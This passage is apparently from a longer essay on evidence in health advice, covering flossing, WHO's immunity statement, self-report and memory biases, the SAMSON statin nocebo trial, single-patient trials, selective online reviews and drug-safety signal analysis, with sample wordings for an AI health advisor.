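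Technique may matter a lot. *Efficacy and Safety of AirFloss Ultra With Essential Oils* cites a review in which flossing reduced decay between the teeth when professionals did it, but not when people flossed their own teeth. In a recent trial of people with advanced gum disease, brushing and flossing worked no better than brushing alone. *The Patient‐Centred Interdental Cleaning Concept* suggests that the patients may have lacked the dexterity to floss well or not kept it up.

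So "no evidence for flossing" means different things for different outcomes. Nobody has run a trial of whether flossing prevents cavities in adults, but trials suggest that it helps with inflamed gums. An advisor could say: "Flossing may reduce gum inflammation a little. We don't have trials showing whether it prevents cavities in adults, but it's plausible, because plaque causes decay. If you find floss awkward, small brushes that fit between the teeth may work better."

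An advisor that mentions only the low certainty could discourage people from trying something that might help. In one of the two experiments in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, people read an estimate of how well eye protection prevents COVID-19. Those told that the evidence was low quality trusted the estimate less, and were less inclined to wear eye protection, than those told it was high quality. Some loss of trust is appropriate when evidence is weak. But weak evidence of a benefit isn't evidence of no benefit, so the advisor should give its best guess along with the certainty. Tim Iafolla, a dentist at the US National Institutes of Health, did roughly this in 2016, conceding to the Associated Press that the highest scientific standards would justify dropping the flossing guideline, but still recommending flossing as "low risk, low cost".

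### Immunity after COVID-19

On 24 April 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) warned governments against issuing "immunity passports" to people who had recovered from COVID-19. WHO's *"Immunity passports" in the context of COVID-19* (2020) stated that there was "currently no evidence" that people with antibodies were protected from a second infection. Further down, it explained that no study had yet tested this in humans.

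Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, point out that readers could take the sentence to mean either that scientists had looked for immunity and failed to find it or that they hadn't looked yet. The ambiguity let WHO suggest that immunity was unlikely without predicting that.

The next day, WHO tweeted that its statement had "caused some concern" and that it did expect most infected people to develop some protection, as UN News (2020) reported. It didn't know how strong the protection would be or how long it would last.

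WHO had good reasons to oppose the passports. Some recovered patients had very low levels of the antibodies that block the virus, the antibody tests needed more validation, and people who thought they were immune might stop taking precautions. Issuing a passport also requires much more confidence than making a forecast. But WHO could still have said, "People who have recovered are probably protected to some degree. Nobody has measured how much or for how long, so don't rely on an antibody test."

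### Scott Alexander's criticism

In 2021 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued that journalists should stop using "no evidence" to mean "false". His Astral Codex Ten post *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication* collects headlines that used the phrase for plausible but unchecked claims, such as airborne spread of COVID-19 in early 2020. Other headlines used it for claims that scientists confidently rejected, such as that vaccines cause miscarriages. Readers who have seen claims of the first kind turn out to be true have less reason to believe headlines about the second.

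Alexander also thinks no consistent definition of "no evidence" would work. If only journal articles count as evidence, there is no evidence for parachutes but there are dozens of favourable studies for homeopathy. If personal testimony counts, there is evidence for alien abductions. Nobody has direct evidence that Henry VIII had a spleen, but he obviously did. In each case a sensible person combines whatever evidence exists with how likely the claim was to begin with.

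Alexander suggests writing "no evidence either way" when nobody has investigated, and "scientists think this doesn't work" when they do think that. It is better still to find out why people believe the claim and explain what is wrong with their reasons. This suits an AI advisor because the user can often supply the reasons.

Astral Codex Ten's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post* gives a real example of a null result moving a forecast. In December 2021 a study failed to find that the Omicron variant of COVID-19 was less severe, and a newspaper reported "no evidence" that it was. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Omicron was less lethal fell from 72% to 63%, and later rose to 80%. By the formula above, the initial fall is right for a study with about a 37% chance of detecting the difference.

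### Doubting a remedy that nobody has tested

The best reply to Alexander is that most untested remedies don't work, so a sceptic doesn't need a study to doubt one. Herbal medicine is plausible in general, since many drugs came from plants, but Skeptic notes that most promising remedies fail when researchers test them.

This is a good argument for doubt, and it fits Bayes' rule. If one in ten supplements of a certain kind has a worthwhile effect, a new, untested one has a 10% chance of working. A friend's success story with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, as in the magnesium example, raises that only to 15%. An advisor could reasonably say, "Nobody has tested this, but most supplements like it turn out not to work, so I doubt it does." Unlike "there's no evidence", that gives the user a reason they can dispute.

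Choosing the prior is difficult. *Science-based medicine conference, part 4* (Lippard, 2009) reports that one speaker sorted priors into rough classes, with homeopathy at about zero and most popular herbal claims, including those for St John's wort, at "very low". Such broad classes can hide exceptions. The failure rate of supplements is also a poor guide to craft methods such as gluing joints, where failures soon become obvious.

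Edzard Ernst, a critic of alternative medicine, goes further in a BMJ blog post, writing that doctors usually consider a therapy ineffective until someone shows sound evidence that it works. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to prescribe, because it protects patients from untested harms and leaves the testing to the people who promote the treatment. But it goes too far as a claim about whether the therapy works. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which sets out criteria for grading medical AI systems, correctly states that rejecting the evidence for a claim does not establish its opposite. An advisor can decline to recommend an untested remedy without telling the user that it doesn't work.

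## What one person's report can establish

When nobody has tested a remedy, the user may still have a friend who says, "I took it and felt better." That sentence contains or suggests five claims, and they need different support:

| Claim | What supports it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| I felt better | The person noticed it and has no reason to mislead | A feeling too vague to judge; poor memory |
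| The change came after I took it | Notes made at the time | A revised memory of how things were before |
| The treatment caused the change | A comparison with what would have happened anyway | Natural recovery, expectation, some other change |
| It would do the same for others | Signs that people respond alike | An unusual body, illness or situation |
| You should take it | A likely benefit that suits your aims and budget | Different priorities; a safer or better option |

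When someone says a friend felt better after a treatment, an AI advisor can believe that the friend felt better and still doubt that the treatment was the cause. If the advisor treats the report as a single claim, it will either dismiss a real experience or accept a cause that nobody has checked.

### What people know about themselves

People are usually the best source on what they feel. Someone who says their knee hurts hasn't worked this out from evidence, and nobody else has a better way to find out. Philosophers call this first-person authority. It also covers what matters to a person, such as whether an extra hour of sleep is worth a drowsy morning. Doctors rely on it every day. *Anecdotal evidence. An oxymoron?*, a post on Science-Based Medicine, a blog that is generally critical of alternative medicine, calls the medical history a patient gives "an extended anecdote".

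This authority doesn't extend to causes. To know that magnesium improved a night's sleep, a person would have to know how they would have slept without it, which they can't observe. People can also know what they prefer without knowing why. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

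People sometimes know at once what caused a feeling, as when a stone in a shoe hurts. But they know because they understand how a stone hurts a foot and can test the cause by taking the stone out, and a bystander could judge just as well. People also can't feel how susceptible they are to a harm. De Vocht and Röösli (2025) point out in *Electrohypersensitivity* that smokers can't sense whether they will get lung cancer.

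Some philosophers doubt that people are reliable even about their present feelings. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), Eric Schwitzgebel describes sincerely denying that he was angry about having to do the dishes, although his wife could see that he was. The example is convincing for moods, and probably for vague states such as low energy or brain fog, but much less so for a pounding headache. An advisor can allow for this by asking about something more definite, such as how often the person got out of bed. It should also notice when a statement that sounds like a feeling is really a measurement. People with insomnia often sleep longer than they think, so "I slept terribly" deserves more trust than "I slept three hours".

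Memory is a bigger problem, because "I felt better" compares two times and the person has to remember at least one of them. In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (1996), Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman had people rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The pain they later remembered depended on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 minutes to over an hour.

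People also revise their memories to fit what they expect. Michael Conway and Michael Ross tested a study-skills course in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984). The course didn't raise students' grades, but those who took it remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. Students on the waiting list showed no such bias. So someone can sincerely report an improvement that never happened, and notes made before the treatment started are much better evidence than recollection.

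### Regression to the mean

A person can accurately record that they improved after starting a remedy and still be wrong about the cause, because people tend to start remedies in their worst weeks, and better weeks usually follow even without a remedy. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose someone's back pain averages 4 on a 10-point scale, and half of any departure from the average carries over to the next week. One week the pain reaches 8, which is 4 points above average. The expected score for the following week is 4 + ½ × 4 = 6. If the person does nothing, the expected scores are:

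| Weeks after the bad week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pain | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.25 |

Anyone who starts a useless remedy in the bad week can therefore expect their pain to fall by nearly half within a month. If they started it in an average week, they could expect no change.

The same arithmetic can make a harmless drug seem to cause pain. Suppose this person blames the pain on a new tablet, stops taking it when the pain is at 8, and feels better. They restart in a good week, when the pain is at 2, and the expected score for the next week is 3. The pain falls after they stop the tablet and rises after they restart it, but this differs from a careful experiment because the pain determined when they stopped and restarted.

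### The SAMSON trial

Many people reach this kind of conclusion about statins, which lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks and strokes. Most people who start taking statins stop, usually because of side effects such as aching muscles. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes SAMSON, a trial of 60 people in the UK who had stopped. All had developed intolerable symptoms within two weeks of starting a statin, and 47 had tried at least two different statins.

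Each participant received twelve bottles, one for each month of a year. Four contained a statin (20 mg of atorvastatin), four contained identical-looking placebo tablets, and four were empty. A statistician randomized the order of the bottles, and neither the participants nor the staff who dealt with them knew which tablets were statins. Every day the participants scored their symptoms on a phone app, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable. They could stop a month's tablets early if the symptoms became intolerable and continue with the next bottle. Of the 60 participants, 49 completed the year.

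| Type of month | Mean symptom score | 95% confidence interval | Months stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 | – |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 12.1 to 18.7 | 38 of 221 (17%) |
| Statin | 16.3 | 13.0 to 19.6 | 46 of 213 (22%) |

Participants were right that they felt worse on statins. They felt almost equally bad on placebo. A nocebo effect is a real symptom produced by the expectation of harm, and Howard and colleagues measured its share of the trouble by dividing the extra symptoms on placebo by the extra symptoms on the statin:

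nocebo ratio = (15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9

So taking a tablet, whatever was in it, accounted for about 90% of the extra symptoms.

That figure is imprecise. The p-value for the difference between statin and placebo was 0.39, which implies a plausible range from about 1 point lower on the statin to 3 points higher. At the top of that range, the nocebo share would be nearer 70%. Howard and colleagues had planned to calculate a ratio for each person and average the ratios, but some people had no more symptoms on statins than on nothing. This meant dividing by numbers close to zero, and the average was a meaningless 2.2, with an interval from −62 to 67. On a statistician's advice, they pooled the scores instead. Participants also knew when a bottle was empty, so part of the gap between placebo and no tablets may come from paying closer attention to ordinary aches when taking tablets.

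The timing of the symptoms did not help identify the statin, although patients and doctors commonly take rapid relief after stopping a drug as proof that it was to blame. When people stopped taking tablets, their symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of occasions with the statin and on 60% with placebo.

The averages hide differences between participants. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* (Howard, Wood and Francis, 2022) describes some who had strong symptoms all year, whether or not they were taking tablets, and others whose old symptoms never came back. Another group reliably felt worse on both kinds of tablet, and one participant may have had a true side effect of the drug. None of these people could have worked out from memory alone which group they were in.

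Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 were taking statins again. We can't tell whether the trial led them to restart, because it had no comparison group and people who volunteer for a year of testing may be unusually willing to try again. *N=1-studies In Statin-intolerance; Objectifying Nocebo Effects (NISONE)* (Mijnster, Roeters van Lennep and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a randomised trial of such testing, which could help answer this question.

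Larger trials confirm that statins cause some muscle pain, though not much. *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms* (Reith, Baigent and colleagues, 2022) combined 19 blinded trials with about 124,000 participants. Over roughly four years, 27.1% of people on statins and 26.6% on placebo reported muscle pain or weakness. In the first year, when the gap was widest, statins caused about one in 15 of the reports from people taking them. An advisor could tell someone who blames a statin for their aches, "The aches are real, and they may well have started when you began the tablets. But in a trial of people like you, dummy tablets caused almost as much trouble, so it's worth asking your doctor about trying again. Severe pain, weakness or dark urine need medical help quickly, because statins damage muscle in rare cases."

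### Sensitivity to phone signals

Some people report headaches, poor sleep or trouble concentrating near phones, Wi-Fi routers and power lines. The symptoms can be disabling, and at least one participant in the research below moved to an isolated rural area to escape the signals. But "the phone gives me a headache" is more a diagnosis than an observation. According to *A qualitative approach to experiential knowledge identified in focus groups*, people often reach that conclusion after a long process of seeing different specialists and doing their own research.

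James Rubin and colleagues at King's College London tested 60 people who often got headaches within 20 minutes of using a mobile phone and 60 people who didn't. In *Are some people sensitive to mobile phone signals?* (2006), each participant sat through three 50-minute sessions, one with a phone signal, one with a steady signal without pulses, and one with no signal, without knowing which was which. Headaches got worse during the sessions and eased straight afterwards, but about equally in all three. Among those who reported phone headaches, 60% thought a signal was present when the phone signal was on, and 63% thought so when there was none. Some of them developed severe symptoms with no signal.

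The participants' mistake was understandable. Nieto-Hernandez, Rubin and colleagues (2008), in *Can evidence change belief?*, report that 93% had used their symptoms to judge whether the signal was on. If expecting a signal causes a headache, a person using this method will take the headache as evidence that the signal is on, even when it is off.

Other researchers have repeated such tests many times. An early review by Rubin's group, *Electromagnetic hypersensitivity* (2005), found 31 experiments, seven of which gave some evidence that people react to the fields. The same laboratories could not reproduce two of those seven results, three appeared to be statistical artefacts, and the last two contradicted each other. The group's update, *Idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields (formerly 'electromagnetic hypersensitivity')* (2010), covered 46 experiments with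 1,175 volunteers who reported being sensitive, and still found no robust evidence that the fields trigger symptoms.

Critics object that the laboratories may have used the wrong frequency, or that the stress of being tested may have hidden the effect. de Vocht and Röösli reply that researchers have since let participants choose the exposure that affects them and have tested them at home, with the same result. In some experiments, participants first took the test knowing when the signal was on, and they got symptoms. Once they no longer knew, their symptoms stopped tracking the signal. These experiments are a strong answer to the critics because they show that the set-up could produce the symptoms.

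An objection that is harder to dismiss is that people joined these studies because they considered themselves sensitive, so a few who truly were could have gone undetected among the rest. BfS's *Spotlight on "The effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields exposure"* (2024), a commentary by the German radiation protection office, accepts this possibility. The studies also tested short exposures, so they bear on headaches that start within minutes but provide little evidence about effects over years.

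Nieto-Hernandez and colleagues told participants whether they had correctly identified the signal. Six months later, those who had heard "correct" and those who had heard "incorrect" rated their sensitivity almost identically. Their individual results gave them little reason to change their minds, because most came from one session with the signal and one without, and a guesser has an even chance of getting that right. The overall results gave them a much better reason, yet 38% suspected technical faults in the study.

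An advisor could say, "Your headaches are real. But in blinded tests, people who say phones give them headaches got them just as badly with the signal off, so I doubt that avoiding signals will cure yours. It's worth asking a doctor to look for other causes." This answer accepts the person's word that they have headaches and disputes only the cause.

### When one case is strong evidence

Sometimes a single case leaves hardly any room for another explanation. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of drug reaction that need no further study to establish the cause:

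- The drug itself forms the injury. Some patients have had kidney stones made almost entirely of triamterene, a diuretic.
- The injury is exactly where the drug was, such as a mouth ulcer where someone held an aspirin.
- A test on the patient reproduces the damage. For a suspected reaction to a drug and sunlight, doctors can put the drug on two patches of skin, shine ultraviolet light on one, and do the same with patches that lack the drug.
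- The patient has an infection with the same microbe that was in the product.

In Bayesian terms, these findings would be extremely improbable if the drug had not caused the reaction, so the likelihood ratio is very large. But if a kidney stone contains only a little triamterene, the drug may have settled on a stone that was already there. Aronson and Hauben note that researchers still need studies to find out how often such a reaction happens.

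Reports of benefit rarely leave such a physical trace. *When Anecdotes Provide Strong Evidence* (Greenberg and Travis M., 2025) suggests looking for a trustworthy report of a large, rapid and lasting improvement in a long-standing condition that had never improved nearly as much before. Nothing else important should have changed, and other treatments should already have failed. Most of this is good advice, because it makes luck and natural recovery less likely explanations. Earlier failures are more ambiguous. They suggest that the person doesn't respond to just any placebo, but each new attempt is also another chance for the condition to clear up by coincidence. If a condition has a 5% chance of clearing up by itself in any month, someone who tries ten remedies for a month each has about a 40% chance that one of them will seem to work.

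### Stopping and restarting a drug

Doctors who suspect a drug is causing a symptom often stop it to see whether the symptom goes away. If it is safe, they may then restart the drug to see whether the symptom returns, which is called a rechallenge. A rechallenge guards well against coincidence if the days are fixed in advance. Suppose someone who gets headaches on one day in ten has a headache on each of the three days they restart a drug. Coincidence alone would produce that result one time in a thousand. If the drug causes headaches on 80% of days, three in a row would occur about half the time, so the likelihood ratio is around 500.

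Expectation is different because it can cause a headache every time the patient restarts the drug. If one patient in ten would get a headache each time just from expecting it, the likelihood ratio drops to about 5, and further restarts can't raise it above 10 unless the patient doesn't know whether they are taking the drug.

The best-known checklist for suspected drug reactions gives this point little weight. Naranjo, Busto and colleagues published it in 1981 as *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions*. A doctor answers ten questions and adds up the points, with 0 for "don't know". The last column scores an imaginary patient whose muscles ache on statins and, as in SAMSON, also ache on placebo:

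| Question | Yes | No | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve after stopping, or with an antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return on restarting? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Did it return on placebo? | −1 | +1 | −1 |
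| Was there a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it get worse on a higher dose or better on a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the patient react similarly to such a drug before? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Is there objective evidence of the reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means a "definite" reaction, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". This patient scores 5, so the statin counts as the probable cause even though a dummy tablet had the same effect. The questions are still useful, and an advisor could ask several of them in conversation, but it shouldn't take the total literally.

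The most informative answers are often unknown. *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients*, a study from an Ethiopian hospital, applied the scale to 52 suspected reactions. About 80% of them were marked "don't know" on whether the reaction returned when the drug was restarted. There is often good reason for this, because restarting a drug after a serious reaction can be dangerous and shouldn't be tried at home.

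### Single-patient trials

A single-patient trial, or N-of-1 trial, compares treatments within one person by switching between them in random order, preferably without the person knowing which is which. SAMSON was a set of 60 such trials. *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*, another set, reported average muscle symptom scores of 1.68 out of 10 on statins and 1.85 on placebo. As in SAMSON, the difference was not significant. But this second set had no tablet-free months, so the researchers couldn't distinguish a nocebo effect from aches that were there all along.

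The method suits a long-lasting problem and a treatment that starts working and wears off fairly quickly. It can't test a career change, and it can't test a cold remedy because the cold will be gone before the second round. A baby's sleep is hard to test because the baby keeps getting older. Baking is easier to test, because a baker can split one batch of dough, treat the halves differently, and compare the loaves the same day.

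For a remedy that is harmless for the person in question, which an advisor has to check first, someone can run a simpler version at home:

1. Choose one outcome, such as sleep quality out of 10, and decide how much improvement would make the remedy worth taking.
2. Score it every morning for two weeks before starting, to see how much it varies anyway.
3. Plan three pairs of two-week blocks, each pair with one block on the remedy and one off it. Toss a coin to decide which comes first in each pair.
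4. If possible, get a friend to prepare identical-looking dummy capsules for the "off" blocks and keep the schedule secret.
5. Keep to the schedule through good and bad weeks, and keep other habits the same. Stop if the remedy causes any trouble.
6. Ignore the first week of each block, in case the remedy is slow to start working or wear off. Average the scores for the second week and compare the two blocks in each pair.

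The fixed schedule guards against regression to the mean, and the daily scores avoid relying on memory. If magnesium does nothing, it will still do better in all three pairs one time in eight. If it helps this person enough to do better in 80% of pairs, it will do better in all three about half the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 4, which would raise a 50% probability that magnesium works for them to 80%. A friend's success story, with a ratio of 1.6, raised it only to 62%. A remedy that takes longer than a week to work needs longer blocks, or the trial may miss the benefit.

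Someone who takes magnesium without comparing it with dummy capsules can still learn whether they sleep better when they take it, but not whether the magnesium or the act of taking it is responsible. If the capsule is cheap and harmless, the cause may not matter to them. It should matter to their friend, because a benefit that came from expectation may not occur in someone who doesn't share that expectation.

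### From one person to another

Proof that a treatment affected one person can be weak evidence that it will affect anyone else. When a child's face swells within minutes of eating a peanut and an allergy test is positive, we can be confident that the peanut caused the swelling, but only about one or two people in a hundred would react that way. A burn from a hot pan, however, is good evidence that the pan would burn anyone. So before passing on a success story, an advisor needs some idea of how much people's responses vary. One report can't show that, though many together sometimes can.

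Whether somebody should take a treatment also depends on how much it is likely to help them. Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, estimate that five years on an effective statin prevents a heart attack, stroke or similar event in about 10% of people who already have blocked arteries, and in about 5% of people at increased risk who have not yet had such an event. Two people could therefore have the same aches, caused by the statin in both cases, and one could sensibly put up with them while the other stops taking it.

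## What many reports and common practice add

Two hundred reports of the same remedy may show how much people's responses vary and reduce the risk of relying on one person's mistake. How well they do either depends on who chose to report and whether they formed their opinions independently.

### Who posts

Suppose 10,000 people try a remedy for back pain. If it is useless, 20% of them improve anyway, and if it works, 40% improve. People like sharing good news, so 5% of those who improve post about the remedy online, compared with 0.5% of the rest.

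| | Useless remedy | Working remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People who improve | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Favourable posts | 100 | 200 |
| People who don't improve | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Unfavourable posts | 40 | 30 |
| Share of posts that are favourable | 71% | 87% |

Most posts are favourable either way. Each favourable post has a likelihood ratio of 87/71, or about 1.2. Each unfavourable post has a ratio of 13/29, or about 0.45, so one unfavourable post cancels about four favourable ones.

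Small ratios multiply, so if readers knew the posting rates, a hundred independent posts would nearly settle the question. A result of 87 favourable posts out of 100 would be about a thousand times more probable if the remedy worked. But readers almost never know the posting rates, and the result depends heavily on them:

odds that a post is favourable = odds of improving × posting ratio

The posting ratio is how many times as likely people who improved are to post as people who didn't. In the example it is 10. If it were 27, the useless remedy would also get 87% favourable posts. If it were a little under 4, the working remedy would get only 71%. Without knowing which of these ratios is closest to the truth, a reader can't tell the remedies apart, however many posts they read.

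People who do well on a treatment can be much more likely to post about it than people who don't. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) compared Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with a clinical trial of the diet. After six months, 64 of 69 reviewers (93%) had lost at least 10 kg, compared with 19 of 71 trial participants (27%). If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who lost that much were about 35 times as likely to post as people who didn't. The true ratio may be lower, because reviewers who described six months on the diet had stuck with it, while some trial participants had probably stopped following it. Fake reviews are an unlikely explanation, since the gap stayed about the same from 1996 to 2012.

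The same researchers looked at reviews of herbal and vitamin pills for fertility. In the first menstrual cycle, 53% of reviewers became pregnant, compared with 38% of women in a German study of couples trying to conceive. That implies a posting ratio of only about 1.8. The true ratio is probably higher, because many reviewers had already been trying for a year and the German study excluded couples with fertility problems. Still, the ratio seems to differ a lot between products on the same website, so an advisor can't measure it for one product and use it to correct the reviews of others.

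Selective reporting can give the worse of two treatments the better reputation. Suppose everyone who recovers posts about their treatment, half of those who stay the same do, and nobody who gets worse does. Of 100 people on one treatment, 60 recover and 40 stay the same, which produces 60 favourable posts and 20 neutral ones. On another, 60 recover and 40 get worse, which produces only the 60 favourable posts, so the more harmful treatment looks better. de Barra and colleagues prove that for any treatment with varied outcomes, some pattern of reporting would make a strictly worse treatment look better.

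The best remedy for selection bias is to find a group whose members would all have reported their results, whatever happened. If a running club put all 30 of its members on the same training plan, their 30 reports are better evidence about the plan than hundreds of posts from strangers.

### Reports that depend on each other

People who post in the same thread haven't usually formed their opinions separately. Some read the same article before trying the remedy, some bought the same brand, and later posters have seen what earlier ones wrote. Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if reports are independent and 1 if each merely repeats the others. If every pair of reports has the same correlation, then n reports are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

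effective number of reports = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 200 reports with a correlation (ρ) of 0.05, the effective number of independent reports is 200/10.95, or about 18. Nobody reading the thread would notice a correlation that slight, yet it removes about nine-tenths of the information. More posts barely help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here.

In the back pain example, with 200 independent posts, the favourable share would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a reader could easily tell 71% from 87%. With an effective number of 18, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and a reader could easily confuse the two.

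More reports don't correct a bias that all the reporters share, because it shifts the average itself. If a model of bathroom scale reads 2 kg too heavy, the average weight of a thousand people who use it will be precise but still 2 kg too high. Similarly, the SAMSON trial used a placebo to separate the effects of statins from the effects of expecting them to hurt. Adding another thousand people who had that expectation wouldn't have separated the two.

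Many people habitually credit whatever they tried last. *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions* describes a survey, using scenarios about a range of illnesses, in which people strongly preferred to continue a treatment if some improvement had followed it. The paper also suggests that this habit makes people more willing to recommend the treatment to others.

Harmless remedies may be the easiest to mistake for effective ones. Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014), in *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, had people treat imaginary patients with a made-up medicine that did nothing. People used it more often when they thought it had no side effects, and the more they used it, the more likely they were to believe it worked. Someone who takes a supplement every day will have taken it on all their good days, so a safe supplement could gain thousands of sincere supporters even if it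 has no effect.

Many similar reports are stronger evidence when the people making them have different reasons to be wrong. If people describe an odd side effect before any newspaper mentions it, their agreement is much harder to explain away than if they all wrote in the week after the story. A summary of forum posts, like those Google's search engine produces, is therefore less useful if it leaves out when people posted and who they were replying to.

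Many reports can also suggest what to watch for, which problems people ran into, and how they coped, even when they don't measure an effect. *Evidotes* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that places research and other people's stories beside a Reddit post. Of 17 people with chronic illnesses, seven used the research to sift the posts, and ten found that the posts made the research easier to get into. Participants were also more satisfied with the information than in their usual browsing. But they rated their usual browsing themselves, and satisfaction doesn't show that they reached more accurate conclusions.

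### How drug regulators use reports

Trials before a drug's approval are often too small to reveal rare harms, so regulators collect spontaneous reports, in which patients, doctors or companies describe suspected side effects on their own initiative. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps these reports in a database, which it renamed the Adverse Event Monitoring System in March 2026. The FDA warns that the database contains many duplicates, that nobody has verified the reports, and that a report doesn't establish that the drug caused the problem.

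Analysts don't know how many people had the problem without reporting it, so they compare reports with other reports. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) explain the usual measure, the reporting odds ratio, in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*. Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues (2024) provide an example in *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality*, for which they searched WHO's worldwide database in August 2023. Semaglutide is the diabetes and weight-loss drug in Ozempic and Wegovy.

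| | Reports of suicidal thoughts | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide | a = 94 | b = 30,433 |
| All other drugs | c = 77,172 | d = 36,064,379 |

reporting odds ratio = (a/b) / (c/d) ≈ 1.4

Schoretsanitis and colleagues give the ratio as 1.45 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.77). This drug and reaction qualified as a "signal" under a common rule, which requires at least three reports and an interval entirely above 1.

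The ratio cancels out some reporting habits. If people report every kind of problem twice as readily for a new drug, a and b both double and the ratio stays the same. If people report suicidal thoughts more readily than nausea, whatever drug they take, a and c rise together. But if patients report suicidal thoughts on semaglutide because they have read that the drug causes them, only a rises. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began reviewing such reports in July 2023, so publicity could have contributed to the later ones.

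A signal doesn't show how common a problem is among people who take a drug. The 94 reports came from 30,527 reports about semaglutide, not from 30,527 people who took it. If twice as many people had reported nausea and other side effects, the ratio would have fallen to about 0.7 and the signal would have disappeared, even though the number of suicidal patients was the same. The same analysis gave a ratio of 0.10 for completed suicide on semaglutide, but it would be absurd to conclude that the drug prevents nine in ten suicides.

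Ratios based on a few cases are even less dependable. For completed suicide on liraglutide, a related drug, Schoretsanitis and colleagues found a ratio of 0.18. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events*, which used the FDA's reports, found a ratio a hundred times higher, 18.1, from very few deaths.

To find out whether these drugs increase suicidal thoughts, researchers needed groups that they could follow. The FDA (2026) combined 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increased risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It also compared 2.2 million people starting either a drug of this class or another type of diabetes drug, and found no increase in self-harm. The agency then asked manufacturers to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts from the weight-loss versions. (The warning dated from their approval and came from experience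 with older weight-loss drugs.)

Later evidence supported another concern about semaglutide. In the summer of 2024, Danish patients taking it began to report NAION, optic nerve damage that can cause vision loss. According to the Danish Medicines Agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect*, two studies of Danish health registers followed, and the agency then pressed for a European review. EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) reports that semaglutide roughly doubles the risk in adults with type 2 diabetes, or about one extra case for every 10,000 people treated for a year.

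By the end of May 2025, Denmark had received only 28 reports of the eye condition NAION, fewer than the 94 worldwide reports of suicidal thoughts, yet NAION turned out to be a side effect and suicidal thoughts did not. The number of reports was a poor guide to which concern was real, and the rarity of the event is a better one. Cutroneo and colleagues consider spontaneous reports most useful for rare events that are often caused by drugs, such as certain severe skin reactions. Reports are less useful for common events with many causes, such as heart attacks, because many people taking any widely used drug will have one by coincidence.

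An AI advisor could say: "Semaglutide can cause a rare eye condition, in about one extra person per 10,000 treated for a year. Sudden vision loss needs a doctor's attention straight away. Some people have also reported suicidal thoughts, but large studies found no increased risk. Such thoughts need prompt help, whatever the cause."

The method can also be used on questions that no regulator monitors. If people in one forum complain of stomach trouble in 20% of posts about magnesium citrate and 5% of posts about glycinate, general posting habits are less likely to explain the gap than either figure alone. The gap would still only be a reason to look further, or to try glycinate first.

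### Arthritis and the weather

About three-quarters of people with arthritis believe the weather affects their pain. They could all be making the same mistake, so their agreement isn't necessarily strong evidence.

In *On the belief that arthritis pain is related to the weather* (1996), Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that patients who believe in this link are mistaken. They had 18 patients, 17 of whom believed in the link, record their pain twice a month for 15 months. The records showed no relationship with the local weather, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Rain in Spain Is Not Related to Your Pain* (1996). The researchers also showed 97 students pairs of graphs that were said to record a patient's pain and the air pressure. The numbers were random, but students saw a strong correlation in two of the four tests. Redelmeier told PBS that people focus on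 the occasions that fit their idea and neglect the others.

This explains how thousands of people could see a pattern that isn't there, but it doesn't show that there is no pattern. The study had at most 540 readings, 30 from each of 18 patients. Even if all of them were independent, it would usually have missed a correlation below about 0.08. The study was therefore good evidence against the strong link that many patients believed in, but weak evidence against a slight one.

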